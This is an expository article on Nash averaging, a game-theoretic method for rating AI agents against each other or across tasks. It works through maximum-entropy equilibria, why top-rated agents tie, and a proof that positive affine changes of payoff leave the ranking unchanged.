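# Nash averaging and game-theoretic ratings: how they rank strategies and why affine changes of payoff leave the ranking unchanged

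## What does it mean to rate strategies in a game?

Nash averaging rates each strategy in a game by its expected payoff against opponents who play a particular equilibrium of that game. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed it for comparing AI agents, either with one another or across a collection of tasks. A strategy here can be a single move such as "rock", a whole chess program, a language model or a test question.

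The resulting ranking doesn't depend on the units of payoff, so multiplying every payoff by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves the strategies in the same order. Some basic game theory helps explain why this property is desirable and why evaluators looked beyond the ordinary average.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A normal-form game is a table giving every player's payoff for each combination of strategies the players may choose. The players choose once, at the same moment. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, set out the general version, with any finite number of players and a finite list of strategies for each. Rock-paper-scissors is a small case, with two players, three strategies each and so nine combinations. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the player who picks the row receives:

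| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The player who picks the column receives the same numbers with the signs reversed, so the game is zero-sum. *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines a zero-sum game as a two-person game in which the payoffs always add up to zero.

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's strategies, and its support is the set of strategies with positive probability. If the row player uses probabilities $p_i$, the column player uses $q_j$, and $u(i,j)$ is the entry in the table, the row player's expected payoff is $\sum_i \sum_j p_i q_j u(i,j)$.

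Suppose both players choose rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. By symmetry, each has an expected payoff of 0. A player who switches to paper while the other keeps the same mix expects ½·1 + ¼·0 + ¼·(−1) = ¼ per round. The change in expected payoff from such a switch, here ¼, is called the deviation gain.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent mixed strategies, one per player, in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability one third. Every move has an expected payoff of 0 against that mix, so neither player gains by switching. Against any other mix, at least one move has a positive expected payoff.

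Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, but a game may have several. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, give the example of two people who want to go to a concert together but disagree about the composer. If both go to hear Bach, the first gets 3 and the second gets 2; if both go to hear Stravinsky, these payoffs are swapped. If they split up, neither gets anything. Going together to either concert is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each picks their own favourite with probability 3/5 and gets only 1.2 on average. A rating based on this game's equilibrium would be ambiguous unless it specified which one to use.

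Every two-player zero-sum game has a value, a number $v$ such that the first player can guarantee receiving at least $v$ and the second can guarantee that the first receives at most $v$. Every equilibrium gives the first player exactly $v$. In rock-paper-scissors, the value is 0.

### How results become a game

The payoff table for rock-paper-scissors follows from its rules. Nobody can write out such a table for chess or Go, because a strategy in those games is a complete plan for every position that might arise. Evaluators can instead play a handful of programs against each other many times and record the average results in a table. Researchers call this an empirical game, meaning a normal-form game whose payoffs come from data.

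Wellman and colleagues work through an example with three bidders and three auctions held in a row. Each bidder follows a simple rule, offering a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what the next item would add to the value of the items already won. They ran 10,000 simulations of each distinct combination of rules and averaged the payoffs. Each bidder earns 51.5 on average when all three use 0.3, and 22.0 when all three use 0.7. In the only equilibrium, all three use 0.3.

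In this example, a small error in the estimated payoffs could change the set of equilibria. When all three bid 0.5, each earns 36.8, and a bidder who switches to 0.3 earns 36.9. Without that 0.1 gain, "everyone bids half" would be a second equilibrium. The table also covers only three of an enormous number of possible bidding rules, so its equilibrium holds only among those three, and the simulator may only roughly match a real auction.

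A strategy in an empirical game can be a complete program or a style of play, as long as someone can assign an average payoff to each combination of strategies. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) uses styles of play, which an analyst can identify from distinct behaviours during a game.

For AI systems the data mostly come in two forms. In agent-versus-agent data, the rows and columns are the same agents, and each entry records how often one beats another. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) point out in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* that a football league has this form too: the teams are the strategies, and the payoffs are points or chances of winning. In agent-versus-task data, the rows are agents, the columns are tasks and the entries are scores. Such a table can be treated as a game between two imaginary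 players: one picks agents and wants high scores, and the other picks tasks and wants low ones. The player who picks tasks is useful because a mixed strategy over tasks is a set of weights on those tasks.

Real results can contain rock-paper-scissors cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues found one among three Go programs in published AlphaGo results. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network in 70% of games. The policy version beat Zen, a separate program, in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Two programs' win rates against each other add up to 1, so subtracting one half from every entry in a table of these win rates turns it into a zero-sum game.

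### Ratings, rankings and the plain average

A rating gives each strategy a number, and a ranking is only the order of the strategies by that number, possibly with ties. Many different ratings produce the same ranking. For example, scores of 86, 85 and 84 put three strategies in the same order as scores of 900, 12 and 3.

The simplest rating is the average. With $n$ strategies on the opposing side, strategy $i$ gets

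$$\text{average rating}(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u(i,j).$$

As Marris and colleagues observe, this average is the expected payoff against an opponent who picks every strategy with equal probability. For rock-paper-scissors it gives three zeros, which is sensible. The result is harder to justify for the Go programs. Averaging each one's win rate against the other two gives the policy version 65%, the value version 55% and Zen 30%. The policy version loses most of its games against the value version but ranks above it because it wins every game against Zen. Without Zen in the pool, the value version would rank first.

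Marris and colleagues criticise the average because it depends heavily on which strategies happen to be in the table, and because real opponents favour their strongest strategies instead of choosing evenly. They also acknowledge that the uniform distribution makes the fewest assumptions about the opponent, since it has the highest entropy of any distribution (it spreads probability as evenly as possible). The average is also useful when the tasks are a fair sample of the work an agent will actually do. It then estimates what a prospective user wants to know, and if two tasks resemble each other, that may be because such work is common. But few benchmarks are samples in this sense, because people build them out of the tasks they have or can think of.

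In an appendix, Balduzzi and colleagues show that a small change to the set of tasks can skew an average. Three agents attempt three tasks, and then the evaluator adds a fourth that is a minor variant of task 3.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average of three | Variant of task 3 | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 83.75 |
| Agent B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 84.75 |
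| Agent C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 87.5 |

Adding the fourth task, a variant of task 3, reverses the ranking from A, B, C to C, B, A. The agents are the same, and the variant measures almost nothing that task 3 did not already measure. The ranking reverses only because the weight on whatever skill task 3 requires has risen from a third of the total to roughly a half.

If tasks 1 and 2 equally split the weight not given to task 3, C passes B when task 3 carries about 38% of the total, C passes A at about 39%, and B passes A at 40%. The whole ranking therefore reverses within a little over two percentage points, and the evaluator crossed that range without deciding how much task 3 should count.

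In a table with four columns, anyone can spot the near-duplicate and delete it. In a suite of a hundred tasks, two that look quite different may still test the same skill, and Balduzzi and colleagues note that the resulting bias is discovered only afterwards, if at all. Someone has to judge which tasks to keep. Theory could supply the weights instead, as when Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its performance across all computable tasks, weighted by each task's complexity. Balduzzi and colleagues object that nobody can compute this quantity and that it perhaps gives too much weight to the simplest tasks. Nash averaging gets its weights from the table of results, by finding an equilibrium of the game between agents and tasks.

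### Payoffs and their units

An evaluator can choose units, like weights, without noticing. For example, converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies it by 9/5 and adds 32. This is a positive affine transformation, which changes $x$ to $\alpha x + \beta$, where $\alpha > 0$.

Such a change preserves order, so the hotter of two days is hotter on both scales. It also preserves comparisons between differences, so a rise that is twice as large as another in Celsius is twice as large in Fahrenheit. It does not preserve ratios of the readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same two readings are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* concludes more generally that science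 has little use for observations whose truth depends on the choice of scale.

Payoffs in game theory, like temperatures, are measured on a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary. This follows from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. They considered a person choosing between lotteries, which produce outcomes with known probabilities. If the person's preferences satisfy four conditions (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

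The construction assigns a utility of 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. Any other outcome is matched with a lottery between the best and worst that the person regards as equally good, and its utility is that lottery's probability of the best outcome. For example, if a player is indifferent between a certain draw and a 60% chance of winning (with a loss otherwise), a draw has a utility of 0.6. The scale is free because the choice of 0 and 1 as end points is arbitrary. If a loss is −10 and a win is 10, a draw is 2. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences, and $20u - 10$ converts the first to the second.

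Only positive affine changes of utility preserve all of a player's preferences between gambles. Suppose a loss, a draw and a win have utilities 0, 0.6 and 1. Squaring these gives 0, 0.36 and 1, which keeps the outcomes in the same order. But the player originally preferred a certain draw (0.6) to an even chance of winning or losing (0.5), and squaring reverses this preference, since 0.36 is less than 0.5. Each player's utilities also have their own scale, so adding two players' payoffs is meaningful only once both scales are fixed. A game is therefore zero-sum only under a suitable choice of units.

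A ranking of strategies that changed when someone replaced $u$ with $20u - 10$ would therefore reflect the analyst's choice of end points rather than the game. Such rankings are easy to produce by accident. Suppose one agent scores 1 and 9 on two tasks and another scores 4 and 4. The second agent has the higher geometric mean (the square root of the product), 4 to 3. If 10 points are added to every score, the first agent has the higher geometric mean, about 14.5 to 14. The plain average puts the first agent ahead both times. Near-duplicate tasks can still skew the plain average, but that problem is separate from the choice of units.

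Benchmark scores are not von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, so using them as payoffs assumes that equal steps on the scale are worth the same, and that going from 40 to 50 counts as much as going from 80 to 90. This assumption is often reasonable for win rates but less so for opinion scales. When people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no initial reason to suppose that the step from 5 to 6 matches the step from 6 to 7, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the steps are uneven, no positive affine transformation will make them even.

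## How does Nash averaging turn a table of results into ratings?

Nash averaging treats the table of results as a two-player zero-sum game and rates each strategy by its expected payoff against the opponent's mixed strategy in the game's maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium. The details differ slightly between agent-versus-agent and agent-versus-task data.

### Agents against agents

Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that agent $i$ beats agent $j$, which the evaluator estimates from their matches. Balduzzi and colleagues convert each probability to log-odds:

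$$A_{ij} = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}.$$

An even match has log-odds of 0, a 70% chance of winning has log-odds of 0.85, and a 30% chance has −0.85. Since $P_{ij}$ and $P_{ji}$ add up to 1, $A_{ji} = -A_{ij}$. A table with this property is antisymmetric. (Log-odds are a choice, and win rates minus one half would also work.)

Now imagine two players who each choose a mix of agents, $p$ and $q$. The first player receives $\sum_i\sum_j p_i A_{ij} q_j$ and the second loses the same amount. Both choose from the same list, and either can guarantee at least 0 by playing an equilibrium mix, so the value of the game is 0. A mix $p$ is an equilibrium mix exactly when no agent has a positive expected payoff against it:

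$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j \le 0 \quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

Balduzzi and colleagues describe such a mix as a team that is unbeatable on average. If several mixes qualify, the evaluator takes $p^*$, the one with the highest entropy. The ratings are the entries of $Ap^*$, so agent $i$ gets $\sum_j A_{ij}\,p^*_j$.

The three Go programs make a small example. The policy version of AlphaGo beat Zen in every game, which would give infinite log-odds, so suppose the evaluator counts this as 99%. The table is then:

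| | Value version | Policy version | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version | 0 | 0.85 | −0.41 |
| Policy version | −0.85 | 0 | 4.60 |
| Zen | 0.41 | −4.60 | 0 |

Against an equilibrium mix that uses all three programs, each must have an expected payoff of 0. The value version's row gives $0.85\,p_{\text{policy}} = 0.41\,p_{\text{Zen}}$, and the policy version's row gives $0.85\,p_{\text{value}} = 4.60\,p_{\text{Zen}}$. The weights are about 79% for the value version, 7% for the policy version and 14% for Zen. All three programs have a rating of 0, whereas averaging their win rates puts the policy version first and Zen last.

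Suppose a fourth program wins 20% of its games against each of the others. Its log-odds are −1.39 in every match, so its expected payoff against the same mix is also −1.39. Neither player would want to use it, so the equilibrium doesn't change. The original three programs are still rated 0, and the fourth is rated −1.39.

### Agents against tasks

With agent-versus-task data, let $S_{ij}$ be the score of agent $i$ on task $j$, in units that make the tasks comparable. Let $p$ be the mix of agents, whose player wants high scores, and $q$ the mix of tasks, whose player wants low ones. Each side can find its best mix with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The player who picks agents solves

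$$\max_{p,\,v}\; v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i S_{ij} \ge v \ \text{ for every task } j,\qquad \sum_i p_i = 1,\quad p_i \ge 0.$$

Here $v$ is the score that the mix guarantees whatever the task. The player who picks tasks solves the mirror image:

$$\min_{q,\,w}\; w \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j S_{ij}\,q_j \le w \ \text{ for every agent } i,\qquad \sum_j q_j = 1,\quad q_j \ge 0.$$

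The two programs have the same optimal value, which is the value of the game. Agent $i$'s rating is $\sum_j S_{ij}\,q_j$, the left-hand side of the second program's constraint. The task weights therefore make the highest rating as low as possible.

The table of three agents and three tasks, in its original form without the near-duplicate, is small enough to solve by hand:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Plain average | Nash average |
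|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 85.06 |
| Agent B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Agent C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 85.06 |
| Nash weight | 23/33 | 0 | 10/33 | | |

The player who picks agents can guarantee 85 by choosing B. To see whether mixing A and C does better, let $a$ be the probability of A. The expected scores on the three tasks are

$$79 + 10a, \qquad 74 + 19a, \qquad 99 - 23a.$$

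The first two rise with $a$ and the third falls. The lowest of the three is greatest where the lines for tasks 1 and 3 cross, at $a = 20/33$. Both tasks then give 2807/33, or about 85.06, which is slightly more than B guarantees. Task 2 gives 85.52, which is higher, so the player who picks tasks never picks it.

That player therefore puts weight $t$ on task 1 and $1-t$ on task 3. Agent A's rating is then $76 + 13t$ and agent C's is $99 - 20t$. These are equal at $t = 23/33$, where both are again 2807/33, or about 85.06, and B's rating is 85. This is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching. Switching to B would lower the expected score, and switching to task 2 would raise it.

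B came second on the plain average but is now last, by only 0.06 of a point. Nash averaging also rates tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues define a task's difficulty as minus the expected score of the equilibrium mix of agents, which makes tasks 1 and 3 equally hard (−85.06) and task 2 easier (−85.52). On a plain average over the agents, task 2 is the hardest, with a mean score of 84. C's score of 74 lowers that mean, but the equilibrium mix gives more weight to A, which scores 93, than to C.

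### The original double game

Balduzzi and colleagues use a more roundabout version of the agent-versus-task game, in which each player chooses both a mix of agents and a mix of tasks. Each player's agents attempt the other player's tasks, and the first player receives its agents' score minus the other's. If the first player chooses agent A and task 2, and the second chooses agent C and task 1, then A scores 89 on task 1, C scores 74 on task 2, and the first player receives 15.

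The payoff table for this double game joins the agents and tasks into a single list of strategies:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & S \\ -S^{\mathsf T} & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

It is antisymmetric, so the same definition of an evaluation covers both kinds of data. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, proved that the simpler game, with one player for agents and one for tasks, gives the same ratings. Write the first player's mixes as $p_a$ and $p_e$ (agents and tasks) and the second player's as $q_a$ and $q_e$. The payoff is

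$$p_a^{\mathsf T} S\, q_e \;-\; q_a^{\mathsf T} S\, p_e.$$

The first term depends only on the first player's agent mix and the second player's task mix, and the second term depends only on the other two mixes. The double game is therefore two separate copies of the single game, with the players' roles swapped. Each copy has the value $v$, so the difference is 0. The entropy of two independent mixes is the sum of their entropies, so maximising it in the double game maximises it separately for each mix. Both players end up with the agent weights and task weights of the single game. According to Lanctot and colleagues, the double form made it easier to present a different rating method from the same paper.

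### Why the maximum-entropy equilibrium is unique

The concert game had three equilibria, which would leave a rating ambiguous. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, give the example of driving, where keeping left and keeping right are both equilibria. Two drivers who follow different equilibria crash. In a two-player zero-sum game, if the players take their strategies from different equilibria, the resulting pair is still an equilibrium, and the uniqueness proof relies on this.

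Let $u(p,q)$ be the expected score, and suppose that $(p,q)$ and $(p',q')$ are both equilibria. Then

$$u(p,q) \;\le\; u(p,q') \;\le\; u(p',q') \;\le\; u(p',q) \;\le\; u(p,q).$$

The first inequality holds because $q$ gives $p$ its lowest possible score, and the second because $p'$ is a best choice against $q'$. The other two follow in the same way with the equilibria exchanged. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Therefore $(p,q')$ is also an equilibrium, because $p$ scores as well against $q'$ as anything can, and $q'$ gives $p$ its lowest possible score. Game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable.

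Each player therefore has a set of equilibrium mixes and can choose any of them, whichever equilibrium mix the other player chooses. The set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two equilibrium mixes is also an equilibrium mix. This is because a weighted average of two optimal solutions to a player's linear program satisfies the same linear constraints and has the same objective value.

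The entropy of a mix is

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Each term has the form $-x\log x$, whose second derivative, $-1/x$, is negative for every positive $x$. Entropy is therefore strictly concave, meaning that the midpoint of two different mixes has higher entropy than the average of their entropies. If two different equilibrium mixes shared the highest entropy, their midpoint would also be an equilibrium mix and would have higher entropy, which is a contradiction. A maximum exists because entropy is continuous and the set of equilibrium mixes is closed and bounded. Each player thus has exactly one maximum-entropy equilibrium mix. In an agent-versus-agent game, both players have the same set of equilibrium mixes, so their maximum-entropy mixes are the same.

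In the three-task example, entropy has nothing to decide because there is only one equilibrium. Another example, with two agents and two tasks, shows what the entropy rule can do:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent D | 5 | 5 |
| Agent E | 0 | 10 |

The player who picks agents should always choose D, since any use of E lowers the expected score on task 1. The player who picks tasks can put any weight from one half to 1 on task 1. D's rating is 5 at every such weight, but E's rating falls from 5 at one half to 0 at 1. Maximum entropy selects one half, so E ties with D even though no equilibrium uses E.

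*Deviation Ratings* (2025) treats the choice among equilibria in two-player zero-sum games as unimportant because they all have the same value. The choice does not affect D's rating, but it can change E's. This matters in practice because linear-programming software returns one optimal solution, which may not be the one with the highest entropy. Balduzzi and colleagues used such software to analyze Atari agents. They did not compute the maximum-entropy solution, but said it should be possible.

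For a zero-sum game, once the linear program has found $v$, the missing step is to maximise $-\sum_j q_j\log q_j$ over all task weights that keep every agent's rating at or below $v$. This problem has a single maximum. Other games are harder, and *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a mixed-integer program for them, with a yes-or-no variable for each strategy marking whether the equilibrium leaves it out. That is practical for two-player games of modest size, but the answer may not be unique.

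In 2018, one referee of the paper by Balduzzi and colleagues complained that it said too little about how to compute the equilibrium, and another wanted a public tool. OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and learning methods, now includes Nash averaging in its *Available algorithms* list, and *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) lists it among the current options for evaluating agents across many tasks.

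### Why the highest-rated strategies tie

In both worked examples with more than one agent in the support, those agents tied for first place. This happens in every zero-sum game. Let $r_i$ be the rating of agent $i$ and $v$ the value of the game. No agent can have a rating above $v$, because the player who picks agents would switch to it. The equilibrium mix as a whole earns exactly $v$, so

$$\sum_i p_i\,r_i = v, \qquad r_i \le v \ \text{ for every } i.$$

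If a weighted average of numbers that are at most $v$ equals $v$, then every number with a positive weight must equal $v$. Every agent in the support therefore has the rating $v$. Agents outside the support have ratings of at most $v$, and agent E is one whose rating equals $v$.

Software usually finds only an approximate equilibrium, which turns the ties into near-ties. Marris and colleagues show that if no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating, the ratings of two supported strategies differ by at most $\epsilon$ divided by the smaller of their two probabilities. If $\epsilon = 0.01$ and the less likely of the two is played 5% of the time, the gap could be as large as 0.2. Someone reading the resulting ranking could mistake this numerical error for a difference in skill.

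The maximum-entropy mix also has the largest support of any equilibrium mix, because it gives positive probability to every strategy that appears in at least one equilibrium. The slope of $-x\log x$ is infinite at zero, so giving a little probability to a strategy that some other equilibrium uses always raises the entropy. *Computing Possible and Necessary Equilibrium Actions (and Bipartisan Set Winners)* (2021) calls these strategies the essential set and notes that a computer can find them in time polynomial in the size of the table.

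How many agents tie depends on how far the results are from what a single skill number per agent would produce. Suppose each agent has a skill $s_i$ and its log-odds against any other agent are the difference in their skills, $A_{ij} = s_i - s_j$. Balduzzi and colleagues call such a game transitive. Both players choose the most skilled agent, or choose evenly among those tied for most skilled, and agent $i$'s rating is $s_i - s_{\max}$, where $s_{\max}$ is the highest skill. If three agents have skills of 2, 1 and 0, their Nash averages are 0, −1 and −2. Averaging each agent's log-odds gives the same ratings up to a constant shift, and so the same order. The same holds for agents rated on tasks when every score is the agent's skill minus the task's difficulty.

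The other extreme is what Balduzzi and colleagues call a cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, in which every agent's log-odds add up to zero across its opponents. The mix that uses all agents equally is then an equilibrium, and Nash averaging selects it because no mix has higher entropy. Every rating is 0. The Go programs also form a cycle, but the value version's log-odds add up to 0.44 instead of zero, so the equilibrium weights are uneven, though the ratings are still all equal.

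For agent-versus-task data, Balduzzi and colleagues state a similar rule that does not always hold: the agents have equal weights exactly when they have the same plain average over the tasks. For example, agents D and E both average 5, but D has all the weight. Equal agent averages do guarantee equal weights if every task also has the same average over the agents.

Between these extremes, one agent, the champion, may beat each of the others more often than not while the rest form cycles. Both players then always choose the champion, and every other agent's rating is its log-odds of beating the champion. An agent that wins 40% of its games against the champion ranks above one that wins 10%, even if the second agent beats the first and every other agent except the champion. A referee of Balduzzi and colleagues' paper pointed out that researchers studying duelling bandits, where an algorithm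 learns from comparisons between pairs of options, also measure an option's shortfall by how likely it is to lose to the overall winner.

In *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Brandl (2016) calculated how often each group of strategies forms the support when no agent has a built-in advantage in overall skill. If the payoffs between $n$ agents are, for example, independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, there is almost surely one equilibrium. Each group with an odd number of agents is the equilibrium's support with probability $1/2^{\,n-1}$, and groups with an even number never are. On average, half of the agents tie for first. With ten agents, the chance of a single winner is 10/512, or about 2%. Real agents differ in overall skill, so ties should usually be smaller than this, but a large tie is not a sign of a calculation error.

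### Are the ties informative?

Marris and colleagues defend the ties. They argue that a rating should group strategies that ought not to be separated, such as those that beat one another in a cycle. Any order among rock, paper and scissors would reflect how often each appears among the opponents. On this view, the Go programs should be tied.

Their analysis of the 2018/19 season of the Premier League, English football's top division, is a harder test of the argument. Liverpool had a better record against every club except Manchester City. But Manchester City only drew with Chelsea, Leicester, Crystal Palace and Newcastle. Among these, Chelsea beat Crystal Palace, Crystal Palace beat Leicester, and Leicester beat Chelsea. The equilibrium puts most of its probability on clubs in this cycle, and every club in the support has the same top rating. Marris and colleagues think this is right because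 all of these clubs matter to a player choosing a team to beat an opponent's choice. A supporter who wants to know which club had the best season will find it odd that Leicester and Crystal Palace, both from the middle of the table, rate as highly as Manchester City.

Lanctot and colleagues object that the method leaves the best agents indistinguishable, often on the basis of very few tasks. In one set of Atari results, four agents tied for first and only four of the 54 games had any weight. Whenever there is only one equilibrium, the number of tasks with weight equals the number of agents in the support. Making $k$ agents tie takes $k-1$ equations, and the requirement that the weights add up to 1 makes $k$ in all, which is just enough to fix the weights of $k$ tasks. If more tasks had weight, the evaluator could shift some of it among them without breaking the tie, and the equilibrium would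 not be unique. So when the equilibrium is unique, adding tasks to a benchmark cannot raise the number with weight above the number of agents.

In the three-task table, agent A scores 93 on task 2 and agent C scores 74, but Nash averaging gives task 2 no weight, so this 19-point gap does not affect their ratings. That is reasonable if an opponent chooses the tasks, as an attacker probing a system for weaknesses would, because such an opponent would not choose task 2. But for someone who mostly works on tasks like task 2, A is the better agent, and a tie between A and C is misleading.

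Ranking tied agents by their equilibrium weights would be a mistake, because a weight does not measure how good an agent is. Among the Go programs, the value version's 79% comes from the policy version's lopsided record against Zen, a match the value version did not play in. If the policy version had beaten Zen in only 60% of their games, the value version's weight would have been about 24%, with its own results unchanged. Weights also fail to measure quality when agents are rated on tasks. A's weight of 20/33 is larger than C's 13/33 because C's scores on tasks 1 and 3 are 20 points apart and A's are only 13 apart.

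## Why does a positive affine change of payoffs leave the ranking unchanged?

A positive affine change of payoffs doesn't change any player's incentives, so the game keeps the same equilibria and Nash averaging uses the same weights. The change then scales and shifts all of a player's ratings in the same way, so their order stays the same. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023), in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, state this as a theorem about games with any number of players.

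### The theorem

Let $G_p(a)$ be player $p$'s payoff when the players choose the combination of strategies $a$. Split $a$ into the player's own strategy, $a_p$, and everyone else's, $a_{-p}$. The theorem covers any change of the form

$$\hat G_p(a) = s_p\,G_p(a) + b_p(a_{-p}), \qquad s_p > 0.$$

Each player has one scale, $s_p$, and the players' scales may differ. The offset $b_p$ can vary with the other players' strategies but not with the player's own. In an agent-versus-task game, for example, the offset in the agents' payoffs may differ from task to task, but it must be the same for every agent on a given task.

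With any number of players, the Nash average of strategy $a_p$ is

$$r_p(a_p) = \sum_{a_{-p}} G_p(a_p, a_{-p}) \prod_{q \ne p} \sigma_q(a_q),$$

where $\sigma_q$ is player $q$'s mix in the maximum-entropy equilibrium. With two players, this is the rating from the previous section. The theorem says that each player's strategies have the same ranking under $\hat G$ as under $G$.

Evaluators routinely make changes like this. Using win rates instead of win rates minus one half adds one half to both players' payoffs. Balduzzi and colleagues subtract the overall mean from a table of scores before analysing it. Neither step can affect a Nash-average ranking.

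### The proof

Suppose player $p$ switches from strategy $x$ to strategy $y$ while the others keep playing $a_{-p}$. Under the new payoffs, the deviation gain is

$$\big[s_p G_p(y,a_{-p}) + b_p(a_{-p})\big] - \big[s_p G_p(x,a_{-p}) + b_p(a_{-p})\big] = s_p\big[G_p(y,a_{-p}) - G_p(x,a_{-p})\big].$$

When a player switches strategies, the offset cancels because it is the same before and after the switch. The player's gain from switching is therefore the old gain times $s_p$, and the same holds for the average gain when the others randomise. In a Nash equilibrium, no player has a positive expected gain from switching. Since $s_p$ is positive, multiplying by it doesn't change the sign of any gain, so the two games have the same equilibria.

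Next, Nash averaging has to choose the same equilibrium from this set. The printed proof uses the same mix before and after the change without explaining why, but the reason is simple. Entropy depends only on the probabilities in a mix, not on the payoffs. Since the two games have the same equilibria, and each equilibrium has the same entropy in both, the one with the highest entropy is also the same. (If several equilibria tie for the highest entropy, which can happen outside zero-sum games, the evaluator must break the tie in the same way both times.)

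Finally, put the new payoffs into the formula for the rating:

$$\hat r_p(a_p) = s_p\,r_p(a_p) + c_p, \qquad c_p = \sum_{a_{-p}} b_p(a_{-p}) \prod_{q\ne p}\sigma_q(a_q).$$

$c_p$ is the average offset under the other players' mixes. It doesn't depend on $a_p$, so it is the same for all of player $p$'s strategies. The new ratings are therefore a positive affine change of the old ones, which keeps their order.

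A positive affine change also leaves the ranking by plain average unchanged. The argument is simpler because the plain average gives every opposing strategy equal weight whatever the payoffs are, so there is no equilibrium that could change.

The argument about entropy would fail for many other ways of choosing an equilibrium. The two concertgoers get 3 and 2 if both hear Bach, 2 and 3 if both hear Stravinsky, and nothing if they split up. Suppose an evaluator always chooses the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Both outings total 5. If the first person gets an extra 1 whenever the second hears Stravinsky, the Stravinsky outing totals 6 and the evaluator chooses it. The bonus doesn't depend on the first person's choice, so it gives them no reason to change plans. The first person's ratings are then 3 for Stravinsky and 1 for Bach. If the bonus comes when the second person hears Bach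 instead, the evaluator chooses the Bach outing, and the ratings are 4 for Bach and 1 for Stravinsky. Maximizing entropy gives the mixed equilibrium in every version, so the two concerts always tie.

Marris, Gemp and Piliouras point out this weakness of choosing by total welfare. Algorithms that trade entropy off against payoff, instead of using entropy only to choose among equilibria, have a related problem, because doubling the payoffs halves the relative importance of entropy and can change the mix.

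### The three agents in new units

The table of three agents and three tasks shows the theorem at work. If the evaluator replaces every score $x$ with $2x - 50$, the table becomes:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Old Nash average | New Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 128 | 136 | 102 | 85.06 | 120.12 |
| Agent B | 120 | 120 | 120 | 85 | 120 |
| Agent C | 108 | 98 | 148 | 85.06 | 120.12 |
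| Nash weight | 23/33 | 0 | 10/33 | | |

The player who picks tasks receives minus the score, so that player's payoff changes from $-x$ to $-2x + 50$. This is also a positive affine change, with the same scale of 2 and an offset of 50, and the game is still zero-sum.

With weight $t$ on task 1 and $1-t$ on task 3, agent A's new rating is $102 + 26t$ and agent C's is $148 - 40t$. They are equal at $t = 23/33$, as before. Switching from A to C now gains 46 points on task 3 instead of 23, and loses 20 on task 1 instead of 10. Because the gain and the loss both doubled, they still cancel at the same weight. Every new rating is 50 less than twice the old one, so A and C still tie ahead of B.

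### An offset on one task

Now go back to the original scores and add 33 points to the agents' payoffs on task 1, without changing the payoffs of the player who picks tasks. Each cell below gives the agents' payoff and then the tasks' payoff:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Agent's Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 122, −89 | 93, −93 | 76, −76 | 108.06 |
| Agent B | 118, −85 | 85, −85 | 85, −85 | 108 |
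| Agent C | 112, −79 | 74, −74 | 99, −99 | 108.06 |

This game is not zero-sum, since the payoffs add up to 33 on task 1 and to 0 on the other tasks. But neither player has a new reason to switch, because agent A still does 10 points better than agent C on task 1, and the payoffs of the player who picks tasks are unchanged. The equilibrium therefore keeps its weights of 20/33 and 13/33 on agents A and C, and 23/33 and 10/33 on tasks 1 and 3. Each agent's rating rises by $33 \times 23/33 = 23$ points.

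The theorem applies here because only the agents receive the 33 points. If the evaluator instead adds them to the scores and solves the new table as a zero-sum game, the player who picks tasks loses 33 more points by choosing task 1. That offset depends on the task player's own choice, so the theorem doesn't apply. Every agent now scores higher on task 1 than on task 2, so the task player never picks task 1, and its weight drops from about 70% to zero. A and C still tie ahead of B, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

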